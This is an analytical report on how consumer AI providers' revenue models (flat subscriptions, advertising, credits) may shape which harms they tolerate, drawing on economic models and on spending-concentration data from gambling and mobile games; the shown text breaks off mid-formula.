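# How Revenue Models Affect the Safety of Consumer AI Services

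## How consumer AI services earn money, and what counts as safety behavior

Consumer AI services are products that let the public use an AI model without writing software. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI are similar chatbots. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and image generators turn a written description into a picture. Most of these services are free to try but expensive to run, so every provider has had to find a source of revenue.

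Providers differ in how they deal with harm. Some refuse requests that others accept, and some sell to adults what others refuse to everyone. One explanation is the revenue model, or how a provider earns money. A company that charges for conversation by the minute gains from a user who cannot stop, while a company that charges a fixed monthly fee gains much less. This explanation is plausible but could be wrong, because providers also face different laws, competitors and customers. Testing it requires identifying clearly where the money comes from and defining safety without relying on companies' descriptions of themselves.

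### The revenue models

Revenue models can be compared by how one more message changes the provider's income. Under a flat subscription, the user pays a fixed fee for a period, so an extra message adds no income. ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month in the United States, is the standard example.

Few providers sell only subscriptions. The usual model is freemium, in which the basic service is free and paid tiers add capacity or functions. ChatGPT works this way. Above the free tier, OpenAI sells Go at $8 a month, Plus, and Pro at $100, $200 or $500, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Go is Now Available Worldwide* reported that Go offered ten times the messages, file uploads and images of the free tier when it went on sale worldwide.

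Credits are units that customers buy and then spend on using a service. Businesses that exhaust the allowance in their ChatGPT plan, for example, can buy credits to continue using it. In-app purchases are one-off purchases inside an app, often through Apple's or Google's store. Replika has sold "gems", a currency that users spend on clothes and other extras for their companion. ChatGPT began showing ads to some American users of its free and Go tiers in February 2026. Income from credits and advertising is usage-linked, because it rises with each message, minute or purchase.

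Commissions are a cut of what people buy through an assistant. OpenAI announced such a fee in September 2025, when it let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Users can now also plan meals and pay for Instacart groceries inside ChatGPT. Sacra's account of OpenAI's business lists no commission income, though, so the amounts are probably small.

Finally, investors can fund a free service, hoping to profit later. ChatGPT's free tier ran for more than three years without ads, and OpenAI still doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18.

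### What a reply costs

A social network can show one more post at almost no cost, but a chatbot's provider has to compute a new reply each time. The model processes the conversation so far and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, on expensive chips. Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on this work, called inference, in 2025, with $14.1 billion projected for 2026. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, was 33%, while Meta's has been around 80% in recent years.

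OpenAI's list prices for developers give a rough idea of the cost of a single reply. These prices presumably include some profit, so OpenAI's own costs are likely lower. In October 2026 the company charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written for its model GPT-6.1 Sol, and a twentieth of that for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. An exchange in which the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 costs $0.009 on Sol, so a $20 monthly subscription covers about 2,200 such exchanges, or about 70 a day. On Luna it covers about 44,000 a month.

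Few people type that much, but agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, can process that much text. Sacra's sample workload of 10 million tokens read and 1 million written costs $30 on Sol, which is more than the price of a month of Plus. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on the $200 Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

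Providers respond by limiting usage. The $500 plan that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 comes with 25 times the usage of Plus, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, and costs 25 times as much. At the high end, a flat subscription is therefore close to usage-based pricing with a large minimum purchase. 爱范儿 complained in the headline of another Chinese report on the event, *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), that OpenAI had halved usage allowances.

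So under a flat fee, computing costs give providers a reason to limit overuse, at least in principle. How strong that reason is depends on the model. At GPT-4's launch prices in March 2023, the exchange above would have cost nine cents, ten times its price on Sol. At Luna's prices, serving someone who sends 300 such messages every day would cost a companion app about $4 a month. Long conversation histories, voice and images would raise that cost. Still, the argument that flat-fee providers have a financial reason to discourage compulsive use looks strong for coding agents and weak for text companions.

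Cost also explains why providers adjust price, message limits and advertising together. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, free and Go users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*). *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice, in which a single provider sets the response quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. In the model, better responses cost more to compute, and the provider cannot see how much a given consumer values quality, denoted θ.

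If the provider improves its cheap plan, some buyers of the expensive plan may switch to it. Serving a consumer of type θ is therefore worth only θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) to the provider, rather than θ, where F(θ) is the share of consumers with valuations below θ and f(θ) is the density of consumers at θ. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this expression equals 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of consumers. A provider that earns money only from subscriptions would give that half nothing useful.

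Advertising can change a provider's calculation, because even a consumer who pays nothing brings in money. In Ji and colleagues' model, some people on fully ad-supported plans gain, while people on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans lose. The provider makes the partly ad-supported plans worse and can then charge more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues assume a monopoly. They also assume that better answers raise advertising income, which they did not measure. Their result is a reason to consider all of a provider's plans when judging any one of them, but it is a weak forecast of what providers will do.

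### Users and revenue in late 2026

OpenAI is the largest case and has the most public figures. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that nearly 100 million people paid in the third quarter, about 8.5% of weekly users. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had counted just over 50 million subscribers.

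The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue in that quarter was nearly 50% higher than in the quarter before. 孙 cites OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that this revenue was split evenly between consumers and businesses. Consumers had supplied about 60% at the start of 2026, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Half of $10 billion, divided among 100 million paying users, is roughly $17 a month each. That is close to the price of Plus, which suggests that OpenAI's consumer revenue still came overwhelmingly from subscriptions.

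Revenue figures in headlines are usually annualized, which means they extend a short period's revenue over twelve months. In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. OpenAI would not tell the magazine how it calculates the figure.

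Annualized advertising revenue depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion annualized. In early December, Friar said the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate includes the year's busiest online shopping day, so it is a poor guide to revenue in other months.

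Even $3 billion would be only 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The August rate was about a dollar a year for each weekly user, enough at list prices for about 110 of the exchanges described above on Sol or 2,200 on Luna. Many of those users saw no ads, so those who did brought in more than a dollar each. The gap between revenue and costs is still large, and investors cover much of it. 孙 reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the quarter's revenue, and Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash this year.

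OpenAI, which plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, wants its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). A provider funded by investors can ignore what each product decision earns, but if the report is right, OpenAI is less free to do so than it was two years ago.

Outside OpenAI the consumer share is harder to pin down:

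- **Anthropic** had third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That total does not separate people who subscribe to Claude from the businesses that are its main market. It is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.
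- **Google** sells Gemini subscriptions and places ads in AI Overviews, the generated answers in its search engine.
- **Meta** earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and uses what people do with its AI features to personalize ads across its apps. Its assistant can therefore raise revenue without showing a single ad.
- **xAI** sells subscriptions to Grok and also offers it inside X, a social network that carries ads.
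- **Replika and Character.AI** both sell subscriptions. They are private companies, and most public figures for their revenue are outside estimates.

### Safety behavior and tolerated harm

A service's observable behavior is better evidence of safety than the principles its company publishes, which are easy to write. That behavior includes which requests the service refuses, what it warns about, what it limits, what it closes to minors and what it sells. OpenAI's rule against ads beside conversations about health, mental health or politics counts as behavior because anyone can check it and it reduces the company's ad sales. The company's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is only a statement until someone tests it.

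A provider's observable choices do not reveal its motives. A daily message limit on a free tier may keep someone from chatting all night, and it counts as a limit even if the provider set it to save on computing. But if users can pay $20 to remove the limit, it protects only those who do not pay, and a description of the provider's safety behavior has to include that.

No provider can prevent all harm, so the fact that harm occurred proves little. The argument about revenue depends on tolerated harm. Harm is tolerated when the provider knows about it and does not use an existing safeguard that would reduce it. The provider can learn of the harm from internal research, complaints or a regulator's letter. The best proof that a safeguard exists is that a competitor used it, or that the provider itself did later.

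xAI provides an easy case. Around the start of 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women into sexualized images, which appeared publicly on the network. Victims and regulators complained loudly, so xAI knew about the problem. It first responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. Some days later, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The announcement showed that xAI could block such edits, but it had not done so in the days before. All three parts hold for that period, whatever the reason for the delay.

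Overuse is much harder to judge. Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a day. The provider knows this from its logs, but long use isn't necessarily harmful, and for a housebound person those hours may be the best part of the day. Possible safeguards include break reminders, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2025, and daily caps, which any provider could impose. But a reminder may do nothing, and a cap would also cut off people who benefit. The first two parts of the test are therefore both open to dispute. The case would become clear if a provider's own research had identified a group of users who got worse, and the provider had tried a measure that helped them and then shelved it.

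### Harm to users and harm to others

Overuse, overspending and bad advice hurt the user, while sexual images of real people and fraud hurt other people, who may never have used the app. The revenue model could affect these two groups of harms differently.

Every provider has some reason to look after its users, because those who notice that a service is bad for them can leave, and the provider then loses the revenue they bring in. This incentive is weakest when the harm is hard to see. Ji and colleagues give the example of a software comparison that a sponsor has tilted toward a product that fits the user's needs less well. The user has no way of knowing that a better answer was available. The incentive is also weak when the harm is the use or spending itself. The difference between a flat fee and usage-linked revenue should matter most in these cases, because an extra hour of use costs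 a flat-fee provider money but brings in revenue for a provider that earns by usage.

When a stranger uses an AI service to alter a woman's photograph, the stranger may have a subscription, but she has none to cancel. A provider that charges $20 a month and one that sells credits both earn money from customers who want such images. The choice between those revenue models therefore probably matters less to her than whether the law, an app store or a payment company can make the provider stop producing them.

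Some cases fall between the two groups. When a parent pays for a child's companion app, the app affects the child, but only the parent can cancel. A user may also follow bad medical advice on behalf of a relative.

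## The economic argument that revenue models determine which harms are tolerated

The argument that revenue models shape safety does not depend on providers being unusually greedy. It depends on the ordinary fact that companies are slower to do things that cost them money. In outline:

1. Some safeguards reduce how much people use a service or spend on it.
2. The revenue a provider loses as a result depends on how it is paid.
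3. Providers weigh that loss against the penalties they expect, the damage to their reputation and their own values.
4. So the harms that providers tolerate vary with their revenue models.

Each step is plausible, and each faces a serious objection.

### Safeguards that cost money and safeguards that don't

Spending limits, daily caps and break reminders are meant to reduce spending or use, so when they work, they usually reduce a provider's revenue somewhat. Many other safeguards make a service more attractive, such as those that stop a chatbot from inventing drug doses. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) shows that a social network can attract more users, and make them willing to pay more, by removing posts that most of them dislike.

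A provider has reason to adopt measures like these however it is paid. If nearly all safeguards were of this kind, revenue models would explain very little. The argument therefore applies to overuse, overspending, and content or advice that someone is paying for, but hardly at all to ordinary mistakes.

### A worked example

Three hypothetical chatbot services each handle 100 million messages and take in $1 million a month. One shows ads that earn $10 per 1,000 messages, one sells credits at the same rate, and one has 50,000 subscribers who pay $20 each. Computing costs $2 per 1,000 messages, between the list-price costs of OpenAI's Luna ($0.45) and Sol ($9) for the short exchange priced earlier. Heavy users send 40% of the messages. Each company is considering a nightly cutoff that would halve heavy users' messages, reducing the total by 20 million a month.

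| | Advertising | Credits | Flat subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Computing saved | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Change in monthly profit | −$160,000 | −$160,000 | +$40,000 |

If one more message brings in r and costs c, each message that the cutoff prevents changes profit by c − r. Under a flat subscription r is zero, so the provider saves money. The provider's incentive depends on whether income rises with use, not on whether users pay. A provider that sells credits has as much to lose from the cutoff as one that sells ads, because both earn more when people send more messages.

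The subscription service gains only if enough customers stay. Each cancellation costs it $20, so about 2,000 cancellations, or 4% of all subscribers, would wipe out the $40,000. The exact number is slightly higher because the service no longer pays for the computing of customers who leave. But if heavy users make up a tenth of subscribers and only they cancel, 40% of those 5,000 users would have to leave.

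The advertising rate in this example is generous. In August, ChatGPT's ad revenue averaged about a dollar a year for each weekly user. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day brings in roughly 25 cents per 1,000 messages, less than the same messages would cost even on Luna. The figure is higher for users who see ads, but a chatbot whose ads earn less than its computing costs has the same short-term reason to limit use as one with a flat fee.

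### Use today and renewal later

A flat-fee provider may earn nothing from a given conversation but still want it to happen, because people who use a service often are more likely to renew. On this view, all revenue eventually depends on usage, and subscriptions only delay the effect. This is the most serious objection to the claim that lost revenue depends on how a provider is paid.

How serious it is depends again on computing costs. In the example, a heavy user sends 8,000 messages a month, which cost the provider $16 and leave it $4 of the $20 fee. If 5% of heavy users cancel each month, they stay 20 months on average and earn the provider $80 each. With the cutoff, they send 4,000 messages a month and the provider keeps $12, so it comes out ahead as long as they stay about seven months on average.

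At Luna's prices, the same user costs $3.60 a month and is worth $328 over 20 months. The cutoff raises the monthly margin from $16.40 to $18.20, so the provider earns less overall if heavy users leave just two or three months early. When text conversation is this cheap to run, a flat fee may even give the provider a reason to encourage overuse.

This assumes that the cutoff causes people to leave. The link between use and renewal doesn't establish that, because the people who use a service most may be those who value it most. Some heavy users might even stay subscribed longer if the cutoff helped them sleep.

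Free tiers further blur the difference between advertising and subscription models. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) models a provider that can put an ad in a reply or leave it out in the hope that the user will later subscribe. The provider does best to show the ad only when the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free reply, and competition pushes it toward leaving ads out. A provider with both free and paid tiers therefore has some of the incentives of each revenue model. How a provider is paid changes what a safeguard costs it, but often by less than a comparison of one month's accounts suggests.

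### How providers weigh the loss

Suppose a provider adopts a safeguard when L < P + R + V. L is the profit it would lose by adopting the safeguard. P is the expected penalty for not adopting it (the size of the penalty times its probability). R is the business it would lose through a worse reputation if it didn't adopt the safeguard, and V is how much its managers would give up simply because they want to prevent the harm.

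Outsiders can rarely see whether a company reasons this way. Meta is an exception, because Reuters obtained internal documents about scam ads on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The resulting articles, included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, contain figures for several of these terms. In one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million over half a year.

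Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the company does not have a policy of waiting for regulators to force it to act. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

These denials matter less for ads from China, because Meta's own figures show the results. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Whatever the reason, Meta tolerated a harm it knew about when it stopped using some of the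 measures that had reduced it.

So at least one large company has compared lost revenue with expected fines. But this doesn't show that the revenue model decides the outcome, since P, R and V may be large enough to outweigh any difference in L. In the worked example, L is $160,000 a month for the ad-funded service and negative for the subscription service. If P + R + V comes to $50,000, only the subscription service adopts the cutoff. If a new law raises the total to $500,000, both services adopt it despite their different revenue models.

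The Meta documents contain evidence for this objection too. In October 2024, executives proposed concentrating enforcement on countries where they feared regulatory action soon. Meta sells ads in all of these countries, so the difference in treatment came from the law. In April 2025, an internal review of online communities where fraudsters trade advice concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google, whose main source of income is also advertising. The review did not explain why. The evidence is thin, but the two companies apparently tolerated different amounts of the same harm.

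### Providers choose how they are paid

Even if some harms are more common under certain revenue models, the revenue model may not be the cause. A company that wants to offer sexual role-play, for example, may choose subscriptions because few advertisers would want to appear next to it, in which case the content explains the revenue model. Similarly, in the model by Liu and colleagues, a network's ability to moderate content affects whether it earns more from ads or from subscriptions.

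This makes comparisons between companies hard to interpret. Better evidence comes from a company that changes how it makes money while its product, its customers and the law stay roughly the same. OpenAI came close to this when it began showing ads in ChatGPT, although it has changed much else since.

### Extreme content on social networks

Economists have modeled parts of the argument mathematically, mostly for social networks. Liu and colleagues compare a network that earns a fixed amount per user from ads with one that charges a subscription. Users range from x = 0, who write the mildest posts, to x = 1, who write the most extreme. Each user gets a benefit of αx from posting and v from reading, minus a penalty for every post more extreme than their own. The network removes all posts more extreme than a threshold y, and their writers leave.

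The ad-funded network aims for as many users as possible. Removing the most extreme posts drives away the people who write them but attracts milder users, and the gain exceeds the loss whenever α is less than √(2v). The network then sets its threshold at y = √(2v). On the subscription network, the fee already keeps away the mildest people, who benefit least from joining, and those who remain mind extreme posts less. It therefore moderates in fewer cases. When it does moderate, it charges a lower fee and sets a stricter threshold, y = √(2v/3).

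For example, if v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, the ad-funded network bans the most extreme 29% of users and the subscription network bans 59%. If α rises to 0.5, so that extreme users get more out of posting, the ad-funded network still bans 29% but the subscription network bans nobody. Liu and colleagues conclude that subscription networks will tend to have either the most extreme content or the least.

More moderation isn't always better in this model. A planner maximizing users' total welfare would moderate in fewer cases than either network and set a threshold between theirs. That calculation leaves out people who are harmed but don't use the network.

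Liu and colleagues also checked their predictions against 67 real networks, paying online workers to read each network's written policy. Only two did not moderate at all, and both relied on subscriptions. Among the other 65, the ad-funded networks banned on average 0.75 fewer of nine types of content than the others on one measure and 0.24 fewer on another. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. The comparison supports the theory only weakly, because it did not adjust for other differences between the networks and covered written policies rather than enforcement.

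### Addictive design and competition for attention

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models overuse directly. Each service chooses how addictive to be, denoted *d*. A higher *d* makes the service worth less to the user overall but makes additional time on it more tempting. In one version, spending an amount of time *a* on a service is worth 1 − e^(−(*a*−*d*)). At *a* = 1, raising *d* from 0 to 0.5 cuts that value from 0.63 to 0.39, while the value of a little more time rises from 0.37 to 0.61 per unit. The user sees how addictive each service is, decides which to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them. Each service earns money in proportion to the time the user spends on it.

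The effect of competition depends on how scarce the user's time is. If she would spend all her available time even on a harmless service, a monopolist gains nothing from making its service addictive, so it doesn't. Two competitors would both make their services more addictive to take time from each other, leaving her worse off. If she has plenty of time, a monopolist makes its service as addictive as she will tolerate, and competition can protect her because she could do without either service.

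When services charge a flat price instead of earning from time, they all set d to zero. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that subscriptions reduce overuse. But Ichihashi and Kim also find that users can be better off with the addictive free services. Using the same formula, suppose a user divides one unit of time between two services and gives up nothing else by spending it. Free services set d at about 0.17 and leave her with a total value of 0.56. Paid services are not addictive, but each charges about 0.15. Together, the two fees exceed what she gains from the better design, so she is left with only 0.48.

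So even if subscription services were less addictive, their users would not necessarily be better off overall. This result depends on users anticipating the addictiveness and choosing accordingly. Someone who badly underestimates it could lose much more from the free services.

### Ads that mislead

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that all users understand what they are getting. In its model, an ad gives each user an impression of whether a product would suit them, and some of the good impressions are false. Sophisticated users know how often good impressions are false, while naive users underestimate it.

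Suppose the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 70% of them and on 30% of everyone else. Naive users, however, believe it makes a good impression only on people the product suits. After seeing the ad, sophisticated users put the chance that the product suits them at either 70% or 30%, which averages to the original 50%. Naive users put it at either 100% or 23%, for an average of 62%. Under the model's assumptions about demand, ads therefore increase total sales only to naive users, and advertisers will pay only to reach them.

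If the ads are misleading enough, the platform chooses advertising over subscriptions and shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users buy too much, so the seller raises its price, which sophisticated users also have to pay. Both groups are worse off than if the platform did not exist. When the platform can also sell an ad-free subscription, sophisticated users return, but advertising to naive users becomes profitable in more cases.

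Competition between platforms reduces the number of ads, but a platform still picks the most misleading option available when it can choose how misleading its ads are.

The finding that everyone loses partly depends on how Acemoglu and colleagues set up their basic model, in which a monopoly platform captures all the value of its own entertainment and users have no gains to offset the damage from ads. Real users of free services presumably keep some of that value. The more robust finding is that advertising is most profitable where it misleads people most, which also gives platforms a reason to choose it as their revenue model.

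### When the provider writes the content

In Liu and colleagues' model of a social network, users write the posts, and extreme posts can drive other users away. This main mechanism is missing from private chatbot conversations, where the provider generates every reply and no other user sees it. An ad-funded chatbot's reasons to moderate would have to come from advertisers, the press or regulators. Grok is a partial exception, since it posted its images publicly on X. Liu and colleagues also assume that users know the rules before they join, whereas chatbot users often discover what a service refuses only by asking. Their model does not account for overuse, because ad revenue in it depends on how many users there are and not on how long they stay.

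In Ichihashi and Kim's model, services choose their own design, as chatbot providers do. But extra user time costs those services nothing, whereas a chatbot provider pays for every reply, which makes addictive design less profitable. Users in the model also know how addictive a service is before they join. Someone trying a companion chatbot for the first time probably doesn't know this, especially when the provider can adapt its replies to each person.

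Acemoglu and colleagues' model can't show overuse because it fixes the time users spend on the platform. It also treats ads as interruptions to entertainment that costs nothing to supply. They note that the model is less suited to search, where people mainly want an answer to a question. A chatbot's answer can itself contain the sales pitch, so the user may not notice a reason to be skeptical. This would probably make misleading advertising more effective, but the model doesn't cover it. Ji and colleagues do include the cost of producing each reply, but they study plans and prices, not overuse.

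### Four predictions

Put together, the premises and the models suggest that different revenue models lead providers to tolerate different harms:

1. Providers with usage-linked revenue tolerate overuse. They should be slower than flat-fee providers to introduce caps and cutoffs, and should make them easier to dismiss. The difference should be largest where an extra message earns far more than it costs. It should be small between an ad-funded service and a flat-fee service with cheap computing, because the flat-fee provider also wants frequent users who renew.

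2. Ad-funded providers suppress what offends advertisers but tolerate commercial steering, or advice tilted toward whoever pays. Meta's priorities in 2022 fit this pattern, according to the documents in the articles collected by the Pulitzer Prizes. It told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, which risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, but classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem.

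3. Providers that live on subscriptions tolerate what paying users demand, including content that harms other people. They have no advertisers to offend, so the main obstacles are the law, app stores, payment companies and the provider's own values. If subscription services refuse popular but harmful requests as often as ad-funded services do under the same laws, this prediction is wrong.

4. Providers that sell credits or other purchases without a cap tolerate overspending. A $20 subscription limits a user's loss to $20 a month, but someone who buys credits can spend that much in an evening and then buy more. These providers should rarely set spending limits by default, and should seldom step in when a customer's spending suddenly jumps.

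## Revenue that depends on a small group of heavy spenders

A spending limit that few customers would ever reach costs a company very little, unless those few supply most of its revenue, in which case the limit can take away most of its income. The prediction that providers selling credits will tolerate overspending therefore depends partly on how unevenly their customers spend. Researchers have measured this unevenness in gambling and video games, where spending also has no built-in ceiling.

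### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is a top share, such as the percentage of revenue that comes from the highest-spending 1% or 20% of customers. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) cites a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers brought in an average of 67% of revenue, less than the 80% given by a common rule of thumb in marketing.

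The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, summarizes the whole distribution of spending in one number. The calculation ranks customers from lowest to highest spender and plots their cumulative share of revenue against their cumulative share of the customer base. If everyone spends the same amount, the plot is a straight diagonal, and unequal spending makes it curve below that diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the total area under the diagonal, so it ranges from 0, when all customers spend the same, to almost 1, when one customer supplies all the revenue.

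The Gini coefficient can mislead because it doesn't show how much anyone spends. As Forrest and McHale point out, it is 0 whether a thousand customers each spend £2 a week on gambling or £200. It also depends on who counts as a customer. About 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. If they all paid the same price, the coefficient for subscription revenue would be 0 among paying users but 0.915 across all users, which is higher than the 0.873 that Forrest and McHale calculate for online betting.

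The measured concentration of revenue also depends on how long the study runs. At one Canadian online casino, the top 20% of players supplied about 80% of revenue in a typical month but 91.8% over a year. In a single month, an occasional player can look the same as someone who gambles heavily all year.

### A year of online gambling in Britain

Many gambling studies rely on people's poor memory of what they spent. When researchers checked the answers of 514 customers of an Australian betting site against their accounts, only 4.1% were within 10% of the true figure for the previous month. Forrest and McHale instead used transaction records from seven operators, covering 139,152 accounts over the year to June 2019. They weighted these accounts to represent 10.23 million.

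The study ranked accounts by the total amount staked, then added up each group's losses. Ranking by losses would have put heavy gamblers who won that year at the bottom and pushed the top group's share of net revenue above 100%.

| Accounts with the highest stakes | Share of operators' net revenue | Minimum staked in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | £70,176 |
| Top 5% | 66.9% | £12,420 |
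| Top 10% | 79.0% | £4,568 |
| Top 20% | 89.2% | £1,389 |

The bottom half of accounts supplied about 0.5%.

The figure for the top 20% is the most quoted, but many of those customers spent modestly. Someone who barely made it into the top 20% typically lost around £100 in the year. Gamblers stake much more than they lose because they often stake the same money several times. The operators kept 8.7% of stakes on bets and 4.2% of stakes on casino games, slots and bingo.

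Forrest and McHale's averages imply a loss of about £275 per account across all customers and about £10,000 per account among the top 1%. Capping losses at £2,000 a year for only this group would have cost the operators at least 30% of their revenue, if nothing else had changed.

### Heavy spending and harmful spending

A person who loses £10,000 a year gambling may be rich or may be missing rent payments. Account records don't show which, so researchers use questionnaires. The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions on topics such as betting more than one can afford and trying to win back losses. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"). A total of 1 or 2 indicates low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling.

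Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, gave this questionnaire to 3,865 people in Britain who bet on sports at least monthly, and asked how much they had spent on gambling over three months just before the pandemic. They surveyed 2,980 of the same people again about August to October 2020. In the first period, the 13.1% who scored 3 or more accounted for 28.5% of spending. In the second, 14.1% scored 3 or more, and they accounted for 43.5%.

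The results varied greatly by product. In online casinos, just over a third of players scored 3 or more, and they accounted for about 90% of spending in both periods. Among lottery players, those who scored 3 or more had a share of spending only slightly higher than their share of players.

These figures are less precise than they look. Respondents mostly seem to have reported what they staked rather than what they lost. A few of them also had a very large effect on the figures, including one who reported spending at least £100,000 at online casinos in three months. In online sports betting, the share of spending by people who scored 3 or more rose from 11.9% to 40.0% between the two periods. That group also includes people at moderate risk, who may not have been harmed. The survey therefore supports the claim that gambling companies earn a disproportionate amount from people at risk, but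 it doesn't give a reliable percentage.

It also shows that people without reported problems, those who scored 0, accounted for 40% of spending in the first period and 44% in the second. A Finnish study described in the review *Gambling consumption and harm* found that the top 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all gambling expenditure. Of these heavy spenders, 29% were problem gamblers, while 54% of all problem gamblers were not heavy spenders. A spending cap aimed at the top group would therefore have affected many people who had no gambling problem and missed more than half of those who did.

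*Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, August 2026) reports similar evidence from a survey of 2,308 Austrian students aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the past year. The top tenth of these buyers accounted for 61.4% of the spending, at about €1,000 each. They were no richer than the other buyers, judging by questions about things like family cars and holidays. On a short screening test, 14.1% of them showed signs of gaming disorder (a loss of control over gaming), compared with 4.2% of other buyers. However, most heavy spenders did not screen positive, and students who screened positive accounted for only 10.3% of all spending.

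Meschik told PsyPost that spending in the sample was even more concentrated than the 80/20 rule would predict, according to Dolan (2026), in *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority*. The published figures don't establish this, because the paper gives no share for the top 20%. The top tenth accounted for 61.4% of spending, well below the 79.0% in British online gambling. Meschik and colleagues base their comparison with gambling on a Gini coefficient of 0.854, but the coefficient can't be above about 0.84 if the top tenth's share is 61.4%. The exact numbers are also doubtful because the students reported their own spending.

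### Why heavy spenders buy loot boxes

The most detailed evidence on why heavy spenders spend comes from a single free Japanese mobile puzzle game that ran from 2015 to 2019. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) uses records of every action in the game. Its 2.5 million players worked through 173 stages with the help of characters that made winning easier. The quickest way to get better characters was to open loot boxes, which give a random item. A box cost five coins, or three with a common discount. Players could earn coins in the game or buy them for roughly $0.60 to $1.20 each.

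Loot boxes brought in 96% of the game's revenue, and 1.5% of players (37,294 people) supplied 90% of it. The typical player bought no coins. One player bought almost 50,000 coins, which would have cost about $30,000 even at the lowest price.

Game companies argue that people buy loot boxes because the items improve the game, while critics argue that people buy them for the gamble. The records provide some evidence that the items aren't the whole explanation. In early stages, one or two boxes raised a player's chance of winning by a percentage point. In late stages, when players already had good characters, the same increase took 50 to 60 boxes. Yet players opened boxes about as often in both.

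Amano and Simonov also used the randomness of the boxes to test whether players want them for the characters. Two similar players at the same stage could end up with very different characters purely by luck. If players want boxes for the characters, the luckier player should then be keener to play. Most players did play more after a lucky draw, but heavy spenders who already had fairly good characters hardly reacted.

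Amano and Simonov then built a model in which a player repeatedly chooses between playing a stage, opening one box, opening eleven, or leaving the game for good. A box has functional value if it improves the player's chances of winning later, and direct value if opening it is rewarding in itself. They estimated these values separately for heavy spenders and everyone else. To split them, they compared how well off a player expects to be in three situations: *V* with ordinary boxes on offer, *V*₀ with no boxes, and *V*₁ with boxes that never improve the player's characters. The direct share of a box's value is then

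(*V*₁ − *V*₀) / (*V* − *V*₀).

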